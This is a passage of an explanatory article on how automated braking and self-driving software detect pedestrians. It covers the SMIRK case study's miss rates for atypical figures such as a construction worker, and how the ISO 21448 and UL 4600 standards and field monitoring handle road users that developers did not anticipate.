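The autoencoder learned from images of a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on three other figures, with about 67,600 images of each. The table shows how many of those images the software missed at all distances.

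| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed after the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The anomaly check rejected all the geometric shapes, as the team wanted, and false positives within 80 m fell from 330 to 23, below the limit. But it also rejected thousands of images of real pedestrians. More than 90 percent of the additional misses were of the construction worker, probably because his clothes looked unlike those in the training data. The system also missed the child often, but nearly always beyond 80 m, where the child is only a few pixels tall and the requirements do not apply.

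The engineers concluded that the software met every requirement, since it missed 3.2 percent of pedestrians within 50 m and the limit was 7 percent. Borg and colleagues do not give that rate for the construction worker alone, but their counts allow an estimate. All the additional misses happened within 50 m, where there were about 30,000 images of him, so his miss rate there was between 8 and 9 percent. If the requirement had applied to each pedestrian figure separately, the software would have failed.

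In the driving simulator, the misses did no visible harm. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a person, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the person started no more than 20 m from the car. It never braked for a geometric shape. But once SMIRK rejects an object, it does not reconsider it, so one bad image of the worker might stop the car from braking for him, and four scenarios are too few to rule that out.

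The team acknowledge that the shapes are a weak test of the words "only if". The simulator contains only what its developers put there, so SMIRK was trained to tell people from cylinders on an empty road. It was not trained on the post boxes, dogs and parked bicycles found on real roads.

Later research has focused on how to derive requirements for learned software in general. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the methods. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025) works through an example, but for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. No study from 2025 or 2026 was found that writes and tests a requirement for people who do not fit the usual classes well.

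### Standards that expect surprises

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. If a car fails to brake for a wheelchair user because its network never learned to recognise one, nothing has malfunctioned. *Safe and Secure Autonomy*, from the American safety-testing company UL, calls such cases "misbehaviors without fault" and names ISO 21448 as the standard that covers them.

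ISO 21448 describes a process and leaves the list of road users to the developer. According to Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, developers first identify situations that could make the system behave dangerously, and change the design if the risk is too high. They then test the system in the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known ones and repeat the process. At the end, they estimate how likely the system is to meet a dangerous situation that nobody has found.

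Any kind of road user missing from the developer's list belongs to the unknown situations, so the standard requires developers to look for such people. The last step, estimating the total risk, is the weak point because a total, like an average crash rate, can hide a failure that affects only a small group.

UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), relies more on reminders. It requires developers of automated vehicles to write a safety case and provides long lists of points that the case may have to address. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division: "You can’t pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". Developers have to supply the argument and the evidence themselves.

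According to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, a UL 4600 safety case has to consider risks involving pedestrians, other road users and people who are not using the road. It must also allow for collecting data in the field and for new types of object and behaviour that appear during the vehicle's life, such as shared e-scooters, which spread through cities within a few years. UL 4600 was written for vehicles that drive themselves, so it does not apply to the AEB in an ordinary car.

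Both standards thus accept that no list made before sale will be complete, and that developers have to find the remaining cases on the road. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how many remain, known as the Good–Turing method. If developers have sorted *N* encounters into kinds, and *n*₁ of those kinds occurred exactly once, then:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

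With a million recorded encounters and 40 kinds seen only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 1 in 25,000. A fleet that meets 100,000 people a day would therefore come across about four new kinds every day. Most would cause no trouble, since the car may well recognise a person in an odd costume or drive past at a safe distance.

The estimate works only if the recordings include the people the software missed, and software that overlooks someone does not log an encounter with a person. Developers need another sign of the miss. The driver may have braked hard while the system did nothing, the lidar may have measured a solid object that the camera software ignored, or a slower, more accurate program may find the person in the recordings later. A robotaxi company can collect all this from its own fleet, but the maker of an ordinary car may learn nothing, because a driver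 who brakes in time for a wheelchair user has no reason to report that the car didn't brake on its own.

Monitoring also comes too late for the first person affected. Cruise and Zoox each corrected their software after a vehicle drove on while someone was lying under or beside it. Until developers find such a case and release an update, the person's safety depends on the car responding to something it can't identify.
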